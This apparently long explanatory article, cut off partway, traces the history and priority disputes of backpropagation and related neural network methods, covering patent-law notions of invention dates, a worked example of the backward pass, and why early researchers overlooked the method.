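# When neural network methods were invented: rediscovery, priority disputes and the role of compute

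## What counts as the date of an invention?

Backpropagation, convolutional networks and gated recurrence are methods used in artificial neural networks, the technology behind present-day image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Several people published each method, often without knowing of one another, and who deserves the credit is still disputed. The dates also matter for understanding why each method took years or decades to succeed at large scale. A common explanation is that computers were too slow, but the length of the delay to be explained depends on which event counts as the invention.

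An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that combines many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The result feeds the units of the next layer. The weights are the adjustable part: with one set of weights a network may read handwritten digits, and with another set it produces nonsense. Training is the search for good weights. The usual procedure, gradient descent, starts from arbitrary weights, runs the network on examples and measures the error *E*, the gap between the network's answers and the right ones. It then changes every weight *w* by a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

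new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

Here ∂*E*/∂*w* is the slope, the rate at which the error changes as that one weight increases, and *η* sets the step size. Training repeats this update many thousands of times.

Backpropagation, called reverse-mode differentiation in numerical computing, finds the slope of the error with respect to every weight in one backward pass through the network. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image or signal, so it does not have to learn to detect an edge separately in each part of a picture. A gated recurrent network processes a sequence, such as speech or text, step by step, and learned multipliers called gates control what it stores, keeps and releases. Compute is the amount of calculation used or available, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.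 Larger networks and more examples require more compute.

### First appearance, working demonstration, usable recipe

A method's first appearance is the earliest public document, in any field, that contains the core idea. Its working demonstration is the earliest reported run in which it performed the kind of learning task people wanted it for. Its usable recipe is the earliest published description that others could follow to get good results without the inventor's help. One paper can supply all three, but often does not.

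The insulated-gate transistor, the tiny switch that fills modern computer chips, is an example from outside AI. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld described such a device in a US patent of 1933, in which a voltage on a metal plate would control the current through a semiconductor film on the other side of a thin insulating layer. In 1960 Mohamed Atalla and Dawon Kahng of Bell Labs reported a working version in silicon, but its behaviour drifted. Manufacturers could make stable ones only from the mid-1960s, after researchers had traced the drift largely to sodium contamination and published ways of keeping the sodium out. The device therefore took three decades to become fit for mass production if its invention is dated to 1933, but only about five years if it is dated to 1960.

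Gaps of this kind are common. In 1935 the sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan studied a group of inventions and found an average of 176 years between the first thought of an invention and the first working machine or patent, and another 24 years before the first practical use. The 176-year figure should be treated with caution, since almost any machine resembles something that someone imagined much earlier. This is a reason to require that a first appearance contain the core idea, rather than just a wish for the result.

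### How patent law divides the same process

Patent law had to deal with this problem because money depended on the answer, and it separates stages that roughly match these dates. *Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), a chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, collects court decisions that define conception as "the complete performance of the mental part of the inventive act". The inventor must have a definite idea of the complete working invention, clear enough that a skilled person could build it without further inventing. In one case the inventors hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size, but had no good reason to expect it, so the court found no conception. Yet the inventor need not know that the idea will work. A draft application that set out doses and forms of the drug AZT for treating AIDS was good evidence of conception,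 regardless of whether the inventors believed the drug would work.

The next step is an actual reduction to practice, which means that the inventor built the thing or carried out the process, with every element of the claim present, and that it worked for its intended purpose. It can be far from a commercial product, and the inventor need not understand why it works, but must recognise at the time that it does. In a dispute between two cosmetics companies, one side had completed successful tests before the critical date, but nobody recognised the success until later, so the earlier date did not count. Filing a patent application counts as a "constructive" reduction to practice even if no one has built anything, but publishing an article does not.

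A disclosure is enabling if a person skilled in the field could use it to make and use the invention without undue experimentation, according to the USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement* (2013). Courts decide how much experimentation is acceptable by weighing factors such as the predictability of the field, the amount of guidance in the text and the presence of working examples. No single factor is decisive. In 1987, a court held that Gordon Gould's patent application for a light amplifier, the core component of a laser, could not be rejected solely because no one had built one when he applied.

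These legal concepts match the three dates only loosely. Conception happens in someone's head, and a notebook can help to prove it, but a first appearance has to be public, so it usually comes later. A working demonstration is close to an actual reduction to practice, but someone must also have reported it. A usable recipe is a stricter standard than an enabling disclosure, which only has to let a skilled reader make the thing work and expressly does not require a perfected or commercially viable version. A usable recipe has to yield good results, and the best evidence is that other people got them. The date of a usable recipe is therefore the most informative of the three, but also the most open to argument, because people can only judge it afterwards and may disagree about what "good" meant at the time.

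Before the law changed in 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent, while most countries awarded it to the first to file. When two parties claimed the same invention, the US patent office could declare an interference, a contest over which party invented it first. The party that first reduced the invention to practice normally won. But an inventor who had conceived it earlier and built it later could still win by showing reasonable diligence, meaning continued work from just before the rival's conception until the inventor's own reduction to practice. Suppose Ada has the idea in 1990 and a working device in 1994, while Ben has the idea in 1991 and a working device in 1992. Ada wins if she worked steadily on the invention from just before Ben had the idea until her device worked, but Ben wins if she set the idea aside until 1993.

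The law could treat the first person to finish an invention as a later inventor if they kept it secret for too long. The USPTO cites decisions that treat an invention as abandoned, suppressed or concealed when its maker takes no steps within a reasonable time to make it public. In one of them, the court considered a four-year delay before filing unreasonably long on its face. Until the mid-1990s, an inventor also generally could not use laboratory work done outside North America to prove an earlier date. Applied to neural networks, that rule would have excluded work from Finland, the Soviet Union and Japan that is prominent in the present disputes.

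For claims with an effective filing date on or after March 16, 2013, priority goes to the first inventor to file. Two people with the same notebooks and prototypes could therefore get opposite results depending on whether the old or the new law applied. The old law used two dates and a rule for trading one off against the other, rather than a single moment of invention.

### When several people find the same thing

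Interferences arose because two people sometimes invent the same thing independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 such cases under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?". It includes the calculus (Newton and Leibniz), the telephone (Bell and Gray, both in 1876) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). In some cases the discoveries were many years apart. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic laws of heredity in 1865, and three botanists each rediscovered them in 1900.

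The sociologist Robert Merton based a theory on these "multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. Two years earlier he had made the stronger claim that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that those made only once need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's thought).

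If this is right, when three people with no contact reach the same method within a few years, the conditions for finding it were probably in place by then, and it is hard to credit the timing to one person's genius. Merton was more careful than the word "inevitable" suggests. The historical record usually omits people who tried to solve the same problem and failed, so no one knows how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes probable.

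Later measurements give more reason for caution. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of multiples proves only that they are possible, because no one compiled it from a full census of ideas. He reviews studies that come closer to a census. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project if the average one was half finished. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every finished protein model in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. If the chance that someone else publishes a given idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else does so within twenty years is 54–67%.

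Important ideas attract more searchers if people can see their importance in advance. Clancy calculates that with a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, the probability of a twenty-year gap falls to 12%. The ideas most at risk of such a gap are those whose importance shows only in retrospect. Neural network methods fit this description well, since for long stretches few people thought that training such networks was promising. If several people independently invented a method under those conditions, that would be stronger evidence that it was easy to discover than the same number of inventions in a field with many researchers.

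Independent inventions of a method show that the knowledge needed to find it was available, but not that anyone could yet do much with it. A mathematician can derive a procedure on paper decades before a machine exists that can run it at a useful scale. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice the method. Merton describes rediscovery as what happens when the signal of a discovery gets lost in the noise of the scientific literature and someone has to send it again. For example, the laws of heredity were in print for most of the period between 1865 and 1900, but readers didn't see their importance.

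### Why the choice of date matters

A method's payoff is the event taken as its large-scale success, such as winning a major benchmark (a standard test on which researchers compare systems) or running in a mass product. The lag is the payoff year minus the chosen invention year. A long lag after a complete invention suggests that something outside the idea was missing. This could be compute, but it could also be training data, convenient software or people willing to try the method. A short lag after a late invention suggests that the idea itself had been missing and that the machines were more or less ready when it came.

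The history of the transistor shows either a long wait or hardly any, depending on when we date the invention. If we date it to 1933, the idea had to wait for silicon surfaces cleaner than anyone could then produce. If we date it to the mid-1960s, when instructions for keeping out sodium were available, there was hardly any wait, because the invention now includes the chemistry that had been missing. Choosing a later date makes whatever people learned in the meantime part of the invention instead of part of the lag.

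People usually find a usable recipe for training a neural network by trial and error, and each trial is a training run that uses compute. Slow computers can therefore delay the recipe as well as the good results it leads to. A short lag between the two is weaker evidence against a compute shortage than it seems, because the shortage may already have delayed the recipe.

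## When was backpropagation invented?

In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* in *Nature*, presenting backpropagation as "a new learning procedure" for networks of simple units. Most later users learned it from them, directly or indirectly. By then at least ten other people had published some part of it. Several were planning flight paths or modelling chemical plants, and one was studying rounding errors. Working through the calculation first makes their claims easier to compare.

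### The backward pass on a small example

A computer evaluates a formula as a series of simple steps, each of which uses the inputs or earlier results. The mathematician Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains the method on a series with two inputs and three steps, and leaves open which operations the steps perform. Suppose they are a multiplication, an addition and another multiplication, and the inputs are *u*₀ = 2 and *u*₁ = 3. The forward pass is then:

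- *u*₂ = *u*₀ × *u*₁ = 2 × 3 = 6
- *u*₃ = *u*₁ + *u*₂ = 3 + 6 = 9
- *u*₄ = *u*₂ × *u*₃ = 6 × 9 = 54

The aim is to find how strongly the final result, *u*₄, responds to each of the earlier numbers. Write *ū*₃ for the slope of *u*₄ with respect to *u*₃, and likewise for the others, counting every route by which a change can reach *u*₄. The backward pass starts at the result, whose slope with respect to itself is 1, and works towards the inputs:

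- *ū*₃ = 6. Since *u*₄ is *u*₂ × *u*₃, a small rise in *u*₃ raises *u*₄ by *u*₂ = 6 times as much.
- *ū*₂ = 9 + 6 = 15. A change in *u*₂ reaches *u*₄ directly, with slope *u*₃ = 9. It also passes through *u*₃, which rises one for one with *u*₂ and has slope 6.
- *ū*₁ = (2 × 15) + 6 = 36. A change in *u*₁ passes through *u*₂, which rises *u*₀ = 2 times as fast and has slope 15, and also through *u*₃.
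- *ū*₀ = 3 × 15 = 45. The only way out of *u*₀ is through *u*₂, which rises *u*₁ = 3 times as fast.

One can check the last figure by raising *u*₀ from 2 to 2.01 and recomputing. This gives 54.4509, a rise of about 45 times the change in *u*₀.

The general rule is that the slope for any number is a sum over the later steps that use it directly. Each term is the slope already found for that later step, multiplied by the step's own sensitivity to the number:

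*ū*ⱼ = Σᵢ *ū*ᵢ × (∂*u*ᵢ/∂*u*ⱼ)

Working backward saves effort because the computer finds *ū*₂ = 15 once and uses it for both inputs. The alternative is to follow every route from an input to the result, multiply the slopes along each route, and add up the products. This example has only two routes from *u*₀ (27 + 18 = 45) and three from *u*₁ (18 + 12 + 6 = 36). But a network with five fully connected layers of 100 units each and a single output has ten billion routes from one input to the output. Those routes run over only about 40,000 connections, and the backward pass visits each connection once.

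In a neural network, the weights are among the inputs to the calculation and the error *E* is its final result. Let *a*ⱼ be the weighted sum that enters unit *j*, *f* the fixed curve that turns it into the unit's output *y*ⱼ, and δⱼ the slope of the error with respect to *a*ⱼ. The rule becomes:

δⱼ = *f*′(*a*ⱼ) × Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ δₖ  and  ∂*E*/∂*w*ᵢⱼ = *y*ᵢ × δⱼ

where *k* runs over the units that receive *j*'s output, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from *i* to *j*. The δs of the output layer come straight from the error, and each earlier layer gets its δs from the layer after it. The curve must have a usable slope *f*′. A unit that can only be on or off has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, so nothing useful passes back through it. Frank Rosenblatt, who built early learning machines, wrote of "back-propagating" error correction in 1962, but he meant rules of thumb for on-off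 units, so the name is older than the method's use in networks.

### Why the gradient is cheap

The obvious way to find slopes is differencing, which means evaluating the function once, then once more for each input after changing that input slightly. For *n* inputs this takes *n* + 1 evaluations, or three in the example above. For a network with a million weights, it takes a million and one evaluations to make each small update.

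The reverse method needs one forward and one backward pass, however many inputs there are. Each forward step adds a small, fixed amount of backward work. Multiplying *a* by *b*, for example, takes one multiplication going forward and two going back, one for each factor's slope. Griewank notes that computing a function and its gradient together takes exactly three times as many multiplications as computing the function alone. For operations in general, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, give a ratio that is always below 6 and typically 2 to 3. They also timed the reverse method on a formula for the energy of a mixed fluid. With 50 variables, it took about twice as long as evaluating the formula itself, while differencing took almost 29 times as long. Between 8 and 50 variables, the reverse method's ratio hardly changed, while the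 ratio for differencing roughly quadrupled.

One backward pass gives all the derivatives only when the calculation has a single output, because each additional output needs its own pass. Training a network meets this condition, since the error is a single number.

The backward pass also needs memory. It used the intermediate values 6 and 9, so the computer has to keep them, and a long calculation has one such value for each step. This was a serious problem on early machines. The method in *Taylor Expansion of the Accumulated Rounding Error* (Linnainmaa, 1976) stored five numbers for every operation, which could go to an external file. Linnainmaa timed it on a Burroughs B6700 computer, using a polynomial of degree 1,000. The run with derivatives took about 20 times as long as the run without, largely because of bookkeeping rather than arithmetic. That is well above a ratio of 2 or 3, but far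 below the roughly 1,003 evaluations that differencing would have taken, since the polynomial had 1,002 inputs (the variable and 1,001 coefficients).

Even specialists were slow to recognise that computing a gradient need not take much more work than computing the function itself. In 1982 Philip Wolfe, a leading figure in optimisation, called it "a common misconception" that the gradient of a function of *n* variables takes *n* + 1 times as much computation as the function, and put the usual ratio at 1.5. Griewank himself rediscovered the reverse method in the summer of 1987, a year after the *Nature* paper, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be computed with about the same amount of work as the function.

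### What each claimant had

Claims to the invention of backpropagation tend to confuse four things. The first is the chain rule for multiplying slopes along a chain of dependence, which Leibniz wrote down in 1676. The second is its efficient reverse form, the backward order of work shown above, which finds each slope once and reuses it. The third is using the slopes to adjust parameters and improve something, by gradient descent or a similar procedure. The fourth is doing this in a multilayer network, where the parameters are weights and the purpose is to learn from examples. The table omits the chain rule because all the claimants had it.

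| Claimant | Efficient reverse form | Used to adjust parameters | Applied to multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley, Bryson, Dreyfus (1960–62) | Yes, stage by stage | Yes, flight controls and the like | No |
| Amari (1967) | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes |
| Linnainmaa (1970, 1976) | Yes, for any calculation | No | No |
| Ostrovskii and colleagues (1971) | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Werbos (1974) | Yes | Yes, in a forecasting model | Preliminary discussion |
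| Speelpenning (1980) | Yes, fully automatic | No | No |
| Werbos (1982) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a proposal |
| Parker, LeCun (1985) | Yes; LeCun had a variant | Yes | Yes |
| Rumelhart and colleagues (1986) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with trained networks |

**Control theory, 1960–62.** The aerospace engineer Henry Kelley published a gradient method for finding the best flight path in 1960, and Arthur Bryson presented one for multi-stage processes in 1961. Take a glider that re-enters the atmosphere and should fly as far as possible. The engineer guesses a setting of the controls for every moment and simulates the flight. The next step is to work backward from the landing, finding how much a small disturbance at each moment would have changed the final range. That shows how to alter all the settings at once, and the procedure repeats. With *s* for the state of the craft, *c* for the control setting,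 *J* for the final score and λ for the slope of *J* with respect to the state, a version in discrete time steps is:

λₜ = λₜ₊₁ × (∂*s*ₜ₊₁/∂*s*ₜ)  and  ∂*J*/∂*c*ₜ = λₜ₊₁ × (∂*s*ₜ₊₁/∂*c*ₜ)

These are the equations of backpropagation if the time steps are layers, the settings are weights and the score is the error. *A steepest ascent method* (Bryson and Denham, 1962) finds the effect of small control changes by integrating the continuous-time counterpart of these equations, which mathematicians call adjoint equations. Bryson and Denham applied the method to real problems, including the re-entry of a glider. The US naval officers McCue and Good later achieved a longer range on the glider problem with a different technique.

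Stuart Dreyfus gave a simpler derivation in 1962 that used only the chain rule. Dreyfus (1990), in *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, showed that training a network is a standard problem in optimal control if all the training examples are placed side by side in one large network, and that neural network researchers had rediscovered the formulas of Kelley and Bryson. Mizutani, Dreyfus and Nishio (2000), in *On derivation of MLP backpropagation from the Kelley-Bryson optimal-control gradient formula*, treat backpropagation as a simplified version of the older formula. Dreyfus had a stake in this conclusion, but researchers without one agree about the mathematics. Griewank calls the reverse method "just a discrete analogue" of a principle that the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin had established in control theory, and Baydin and colleagues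 also trace its essence to his work.

The argument against crediting the control theorists is that their version was less general. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who is himself a party to the current dispute over credit, reviewed their papers in *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014). He reports that they passed slopes from each stage to the one before it using full matrices, and did not deal explicitly with links that skip a stage or with the computation saved when most connections are absent. Griewank's small graph has such a link, because *u*₂ feeds *u*₄ directly as well as through *u*₃. A stage-by-stage method can handle it by carrying *u*₂ along as an extra part of the state, and Schmidhuber allows that such refinements may have seemed obvious at the time. The objection also matters little for the plain layered networks that people first trained this way, in which each layer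 feeds only the next. The larger gap is that the control theorists did not propose training a network on examples.

In 1967, the Japanese engineer Shun'ichi Amari proposed a theory of adaptive pattern classifiers that used gradient descent, one example at a time, to train systems that included multilayer networks. His student Saito simulated a five-layer network with two adjustable layers, which learned to separate patterns that no single straight boundary can divide. Gradient descent in a multilayer network is therefore older than any general statement of the reverse method. With only two adjustable layers, the slopes can be worked out by hand and even an inefficient calculation takes little computing, so Amari did not need the reverse method, which makes training large networks practical.

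**Chemical engineering and circuits.** Griewank reports that a chemical engineer named Ostrowski (others write Ostrovskii) discovered the reverse method and used it on process models about five years before Linnainmaa, or around 1965. Ostrovskii and colleagues published in 1971, so the earlier, unpublished use does not count as a first appearance. Griewank also credits Gary Hachtel and others with computing gradients in reverse for electronic circuits in the 1960s, but the paper he cites is from 1971 too.

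**Linnainmaa, 1970 and 1976.** Seppo Linnainmaa was a student at the University of Helsinki. He told Griewank that he thought of the method in 1970, one sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. He was studying rounding errors. Computers keep only so many digits, so every step introduces a tiny error, and he wanted to know how much each one contributes to the error in the final answer. Multiplying each error by the backward slope at that step gives its contribution. In the example above, if the computer stores *u*₂ as 6.001 instead of 6, the final result is about 0.015 too high, because *ū*₂ is 15.

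Linnainmaa's master's thesis, in Finnish, contained the method and, according to Schmidhuber, FORTRAN code for it. The English paper followed six years later and sets out the procedure as a numbered algorithm. The algorithm sets the coefficient of the final result to 1 and all others to zero, then reads the record of the calculation in reverse. At each operation, it multiplies the coefficient by the stored slopes and adds the products to the operands' coefficients. This is the backward pass described above, and it works for any series of operations, however they are connected. Linnainmaa also states that the coefficients for the initial values are partial derivatives. He recommends using them to test numerical methods and to find the most critical steps of a calculation, but he never suggests using them to change the inputs and improve the result. He also did not promote the method as an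 efficient way to compute gradients, and Griewank found that it had attracted little attention before the late 1980s.

**Werbos, 1971 to 1982.** Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, arrived at the idea in about 1971 while trying to turn Freud's notion of a flow of psychic energy into mathematics. From the start, he intended it for multilayer networks with smooth units instead of on-off ones. His committee wanted a more respectable topic, so his 1974 thesis used the method to fit a model that forecast nationalism and political assimilation from data on past decades. The usual fitting procedure had been too slow, and the backward pass made the work feasible. Baydin and colleagues credit the thesis with a formal version for variables ordered by their dependencies, which covers any pattern of connections.

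Schmidhuber finds only a preliminary discussion of neural networks in Werbos's thesis, in one section. He dates the first application of the efficient method to neural networks to a conference paper that Werbos gave in 1981 and published in 1982. Werbos's difficulties in getting published partly explain why the method made so little impression at first, and why about a decade separates his private work on it from its publication.

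**Speelpenning, 1980.** Bert Speelpenning, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, came to the reverse method through the design of compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions. His supervisor had asked for a way to generate efficient derivative code automatically. Speelpenning's system took an ordinary program and produced the reverse calculation by itself, and Baydin and colleagues call it the first implementation that was really automatic. His thesis had no connection with learning, but modern machine-learning software does the same job as his system.

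**Parker and LeCun, 1985.** David Parker described backpropagation for neural networks in a 1985 report. The *Dr. Dobb's Journal* column *Programming Paradigms* still called him one of the method's "independent discoverers" in 1989. Yann LeCun published a closely related but different procedure in French the same year as Parker's report. It passed desired outputs backward through the network instead of slopes.

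**Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1982 to 1986.** The psychologist David Rumelhart found the method in about 1982. He started with an existing rule for training a single layer of units, worked out how to extend it to several layers of linear units, and then replaced these with smooth nonlinear ones. He recognised the result as gradient descent only afterwards. Baydin and colleagues report that his group learned of Parker's work after making its own discovery, and that Werbos's work went largely unappreciated until Parker came across it. In a reply quoted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Hinton wrote, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation".

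The group's main addition was evidence about what trained networks do, which the earlier work on rounding, flight paths and forecasting lacked. In one experiment in the *Nature* paper, a network with six inputs, two hidden units (units that are neither inputs nor outputs) and one output learned to tell whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical about its middle. No network without hidden units can do this. Training took 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows. In another experiment, a larger network learned facts about two invented family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. Given a person and a relationship, it had to name the relative. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it answered the remaining four correctly. Some of its hidden units represented nationality, generation and branch of the family, although nothing in the input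 marked these features.

By a rough count, the symmetry experiment took about ten million arithmetic operations. The IBM 7094 that Linnainmaa could use in Copenhagen in 1970 would have needed a few minutes. Computers were therefore already fast enough for that run, though the researchers presumably needed many runs to find settings that worked.

### First appearance, demonstration and recipe

The best date for the first appearance of backpropagation is 1970, when Linnainmaa's thesis gave the reverse method in full generality as an explicit algorithm. The thesis was about rounding errors, but that does not affect the date. The date does depend on counting a Finnish master's thesis as a public document. If it doesn't count, the best date is 1971, when Ostrovskii and colleagues published, rather than 1976, when Linnainmaa's English paper appeared.

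There is a serious case for 1960, because Kelley's method already had the backward pass and, unlike Linnainmaa's, used it to adjust parameters. Whether Kelley's method contains the core idea depends on how much generality matters. Someone interested in modern software, which differentiates arbitrary programs, has good reason to prefer Linnainmaa's method and the 1970 date, but Kelley's control-theory form would have been enough for the layered networks of the 1980s.

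The first working demonstration of backpropagation in a network was published in 1986, or 1985 if one counts the technical report that Rumelhart's group circulated. The date moves to 1974 if one counts Werbos's forecasting model. Werbos used the method to learn from data, so the only possible objection is that he trained a statistical model and not a network. That objection is reasonable if the demonstration has to show hidden units learning useful features, which is what people later wanted from backpropagation. Saito's simulation was earlier than either, but it demonstrated gradient descent in a network without the efficient backward pass.

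The usable recipe is harder to date, and a range of 1986 to 1989 fits better than a single year. The 1986 publications gave the equations together with practical instructions, such as starting from small random weights and letting each update carry over part of the previous one. NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that learned to pronounce English text, was a popular success in 1987, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that outsiders could follow those instructions, because one of its makers, Terrence Sejnowski, had learned the method from Rumelhart in person. Better evidence came by 1989, when researchers outside the original group were using the method as a standard tool. In one comparison on electric-power and vowel-recognition data, networks trained with it were at least as accurate as classification trees, an established statistical technique. In the same year, Hinton's *Connectionist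 Learning Procedures* reviewed a family of gradient-descent procedures for training hidden units. These networks had only a few layers, and reliable instructions for training much deeper ones did not exist until after 2000.

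## Why was backpropagation ignored before 1986?

Neural network researchers in the early 1960s knew they lacked something like backpropagation. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a thesis based on interviews with many of the participants, quotes a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins reported that nobody had found a general way to teach a network's intermediate layers. A year later, Rosenblatt included the same problem in a list of fifteen open ones. Nils Nilsson, who wrote an early textbook on learning machines, says in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that the failure to solve it was the main reason neural networks fell out of favour in the 1960s. Yet control theorists already had the backward pass, and by about 1971 Werbos had a version meant for networks. Slow computers may partly explain why backpropagation was ignored, but most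 of the reasons participants give have little to do with computers.

### Units that were only on or off

Most early researchers built their networks from units that output either 0 or 1. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts introduced this model in 1943, treating the firing of a nerve cell as a true-or-false statement in logic. Suppose such a unit switches on when its weighted sum is above 0, and a small change in one weight raises the sum from 0.30 to 0.31. The output is still 1 and the error stays the same, so gradient descent cannot determine which way to move the weight. Rumelhart's group instead used a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵃ), where *a* is the weighted sum. With that curve, the same change raises the output from 0.574 to 0.577, and the backward pass can use this slope to adjust the weight.

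Bernard Widrow of Stanford came close to backpropagation. From about 1960, he and his student Marcian Hoff trained single on-off units by gradient descent. The jump in a unit's output didn't matter because they measured the error on the weighted sum, before the unit turned it into a 0 or a 1. This method fails for a hidden unit, which affects the final error only through its output, and that output jumps between 0 and 1. Widrow's group used a rule of thumb instead. When the network gave a wrong answer, they adjusted the hidden units whose outputs were easiest to change. In 1962 Widrow reported success with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but the rule wasn't guaranteed to work, and the group moved on to adaptive antennas and noise filters.

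Widrow later recalled that he and his colleagues "would have given our eye teeth to come up with something like backprop". He explained that their units all had sharp jumps, that backpropagation needs smooth units, and that no one knew anything about this at the time. That last claim is too strong, since Rosenblatt's 1962 book analysed units with continuous outputs and Amari applied gradient descent to multilayer networks in 1967. But most researchers had reasons not to use smooth units. They believed that real nerve cells were all-or-nothing devices, and in Mind Matters News' *Paul Werbos* (2021), Werbos remembers a general feeling that only a digital model was scientific.

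Terrence Sejnowski, who built NETtalk, reread Nilsson's 1965 textbook while writing an introduction for its new edition. He told Olazaran that replacing the jump in a neuron's output with a smooth curve looks like a very small change but makes all the difference mathematically. This explains well why Widrow and Rosenblatt missed backpropagation, but not what happened to the people who already had it.

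### A method for rounding errors

Linnainmaa's Finnish thesis was about rounding errors, not neural networks, so someone looking for an efficient way to compute gradients had little reason to open it. He had studied some optimisation at Helsinki, a field where better gradients would have been useful, but Griewank reports that the subject did not particularly interest him. His work drew little response until Griewank telephoned him from Argonne National Laboratory in the late 1980s. By then Linnainmaa had moved into artificial intelligence, which for him meant simulating and optimising transport systems.

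This explains why nobody learned the method from Linnainmaa, but it doesn't explain as well why network researchers did not find it elsewhere, because the control theorists had published in English and were not obscure. In 1969 Bryson and the Harvard engineer Yu-Chi Ho included a mathematically similar procedure in a textbook, *Applied Optimal Control*. If Werbos's story about Ho is right, even someone who knew that mathematics might not recognise it in a network.

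### Werbos's account

Nearly everything known about Werbos's difficulties comes from his own accounts. He described them to Olazaran in 1989, to James Anderson and Edward Rosenfeld in a 1993 interview, and again in Mind Matters News' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021). The 1993 account is the most detailed, and he gave it about two decades after the events.

By that account, Werbos had spent three months of a computing course at Harvard on a physics project that failed. He offered to submit his method for training multilayer networks instead. Ho was sceptical. He told Werbos to take an incomplete and wanted to see some theorems first. In the 2021 version, Werbos offered a small demonstration that would recognise characters, and Ho said it would never work "in a million years".

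Werbos's thesis committee was also unenthusiastic, and told him to find an established scientist to vouch for the idea. Stephen Grossberg, a leading theorist of neural networks, replied that the idea was either wrong or already known, but he was not sure which. Jerome Lettvin, a neurophysiologist, objected to any talk of purpose in the brain. Werbos then cut his proposal down to a paper of about 20 pages on training a multilayer network. The committee agreed that the method would work, but thought it too simple for a Harvard doctorate. By then his funding had stopped, and he remembers living on soybean soup in a slum apartment. The political scientist Karl Deutsch helped him by proposing that he test the method on a forecasting problem that Deutsch's own students had failed to solve.

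The best-known episode is his meeting with Marvin Minsky of MIT. Minsky and Seymour Papert had published *Perceptrons* in 1969, a book that proved strict limits on networks with one trainable layer and guessed that adding layers would not help much. Werbos brought recordings of nerve activity in which spikes came in volleys of varying strength, and argued that a smooth unit was therefore realistic. His three accounts of the reply differ in tone:

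- In 1989 he said that Minsky had called the work unpromising and insisted that every modeller knew neurons to be on-off devices.
- In 1993 he said that Minsky had worried that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists.
- In 2021 he added that he had offered to make Minsky a co-author, and that Minsky had feared for his reputation.

Every version centres on the on-off neuron, so that part is probably reliable. Minsky also gave the story some support when Olazaran interviewed him in October 1989, almost four weeks before interviewing Werbos. He volunteered that someone had had the idea of backpropagation early on, but could not recall the name, and agreed at once when Olazaran suggested Werbos. However, he did not describe a meeting, and he said he dismissed the idea because the method learned slowly and tended to get stuck.

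Other details changed over the years. Ho sat on the thesis committee in the 1993 account but not in the 2021 one, and the number of students who had failed at Deutsch's problem grew from ten to "dozens". These discrepancies don't affect the outline of the story, but they are reasons not to treat the remembered dialogue as a transcript.

Werbos still had trouble getting his work read after he received his degree. In 1975 he gave his thesis, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition. Kanal has written that it soon disappeared under the other papers on his desk, and he wondered whether he would have read it if the title had mentioned multilayer networks. His account is valuable evidence because he ignored the work himself and had nothing to gain by admitting it.

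Werbos then worked on a US Defense Department model for forecasting conflict. He tested it on Latin American data and found that it explained about 0.2% of the variation. His report described backpropagation in detail, but he says officials kept the report out of the department's document system because the finding embarrassed them. A journal version in 1978 mentioned the method but, because of page limits, left out the appendix that explained it. At the Department of Energy he applied the method to a model of the natural gas market, and by his account the results were again too sensitive to release. The paper on this work appeared only in 1988.

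If Werbos is right about the motives, the officials disliked what he had found with backpropagation, not the method itself. The description of the method was lost along with the findings. Werbos made one direct attempt to return to networks, in about 1981, when he asked the mathematician Charles Smith to fund the work. Smith thought the idea workable but told Werbos, who was then a civil servant, that he was not the right person to pursue it. Smith later helped to finance Rumelhart's group. Rumelhart told Olazaran that he had not heard of Werbos until well after his own group published.

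### Three years of hesitation

Rumelhart had the method in 1982, worked in a group devoted to neural networks and did not need a committee's permission, but he and his colleagues still took about three years to write it up. Rumelhart (*Interview with David E. Rumelhart*, Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993) and Hinton both describe the delay as largely their own doing in interviews for the oral history *Talking Nets*.

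When Rumelhart explained the idea, Hinton argued that it would not work. He took his first argument from Rosenblatt's book. If two hidden units start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same output and receive the same δ in the backward pass, so every update changes them in the same way. They remain identical and are no more useful than a single unit. Starting with small random weights avoids this problem because the units differ from the beginning.

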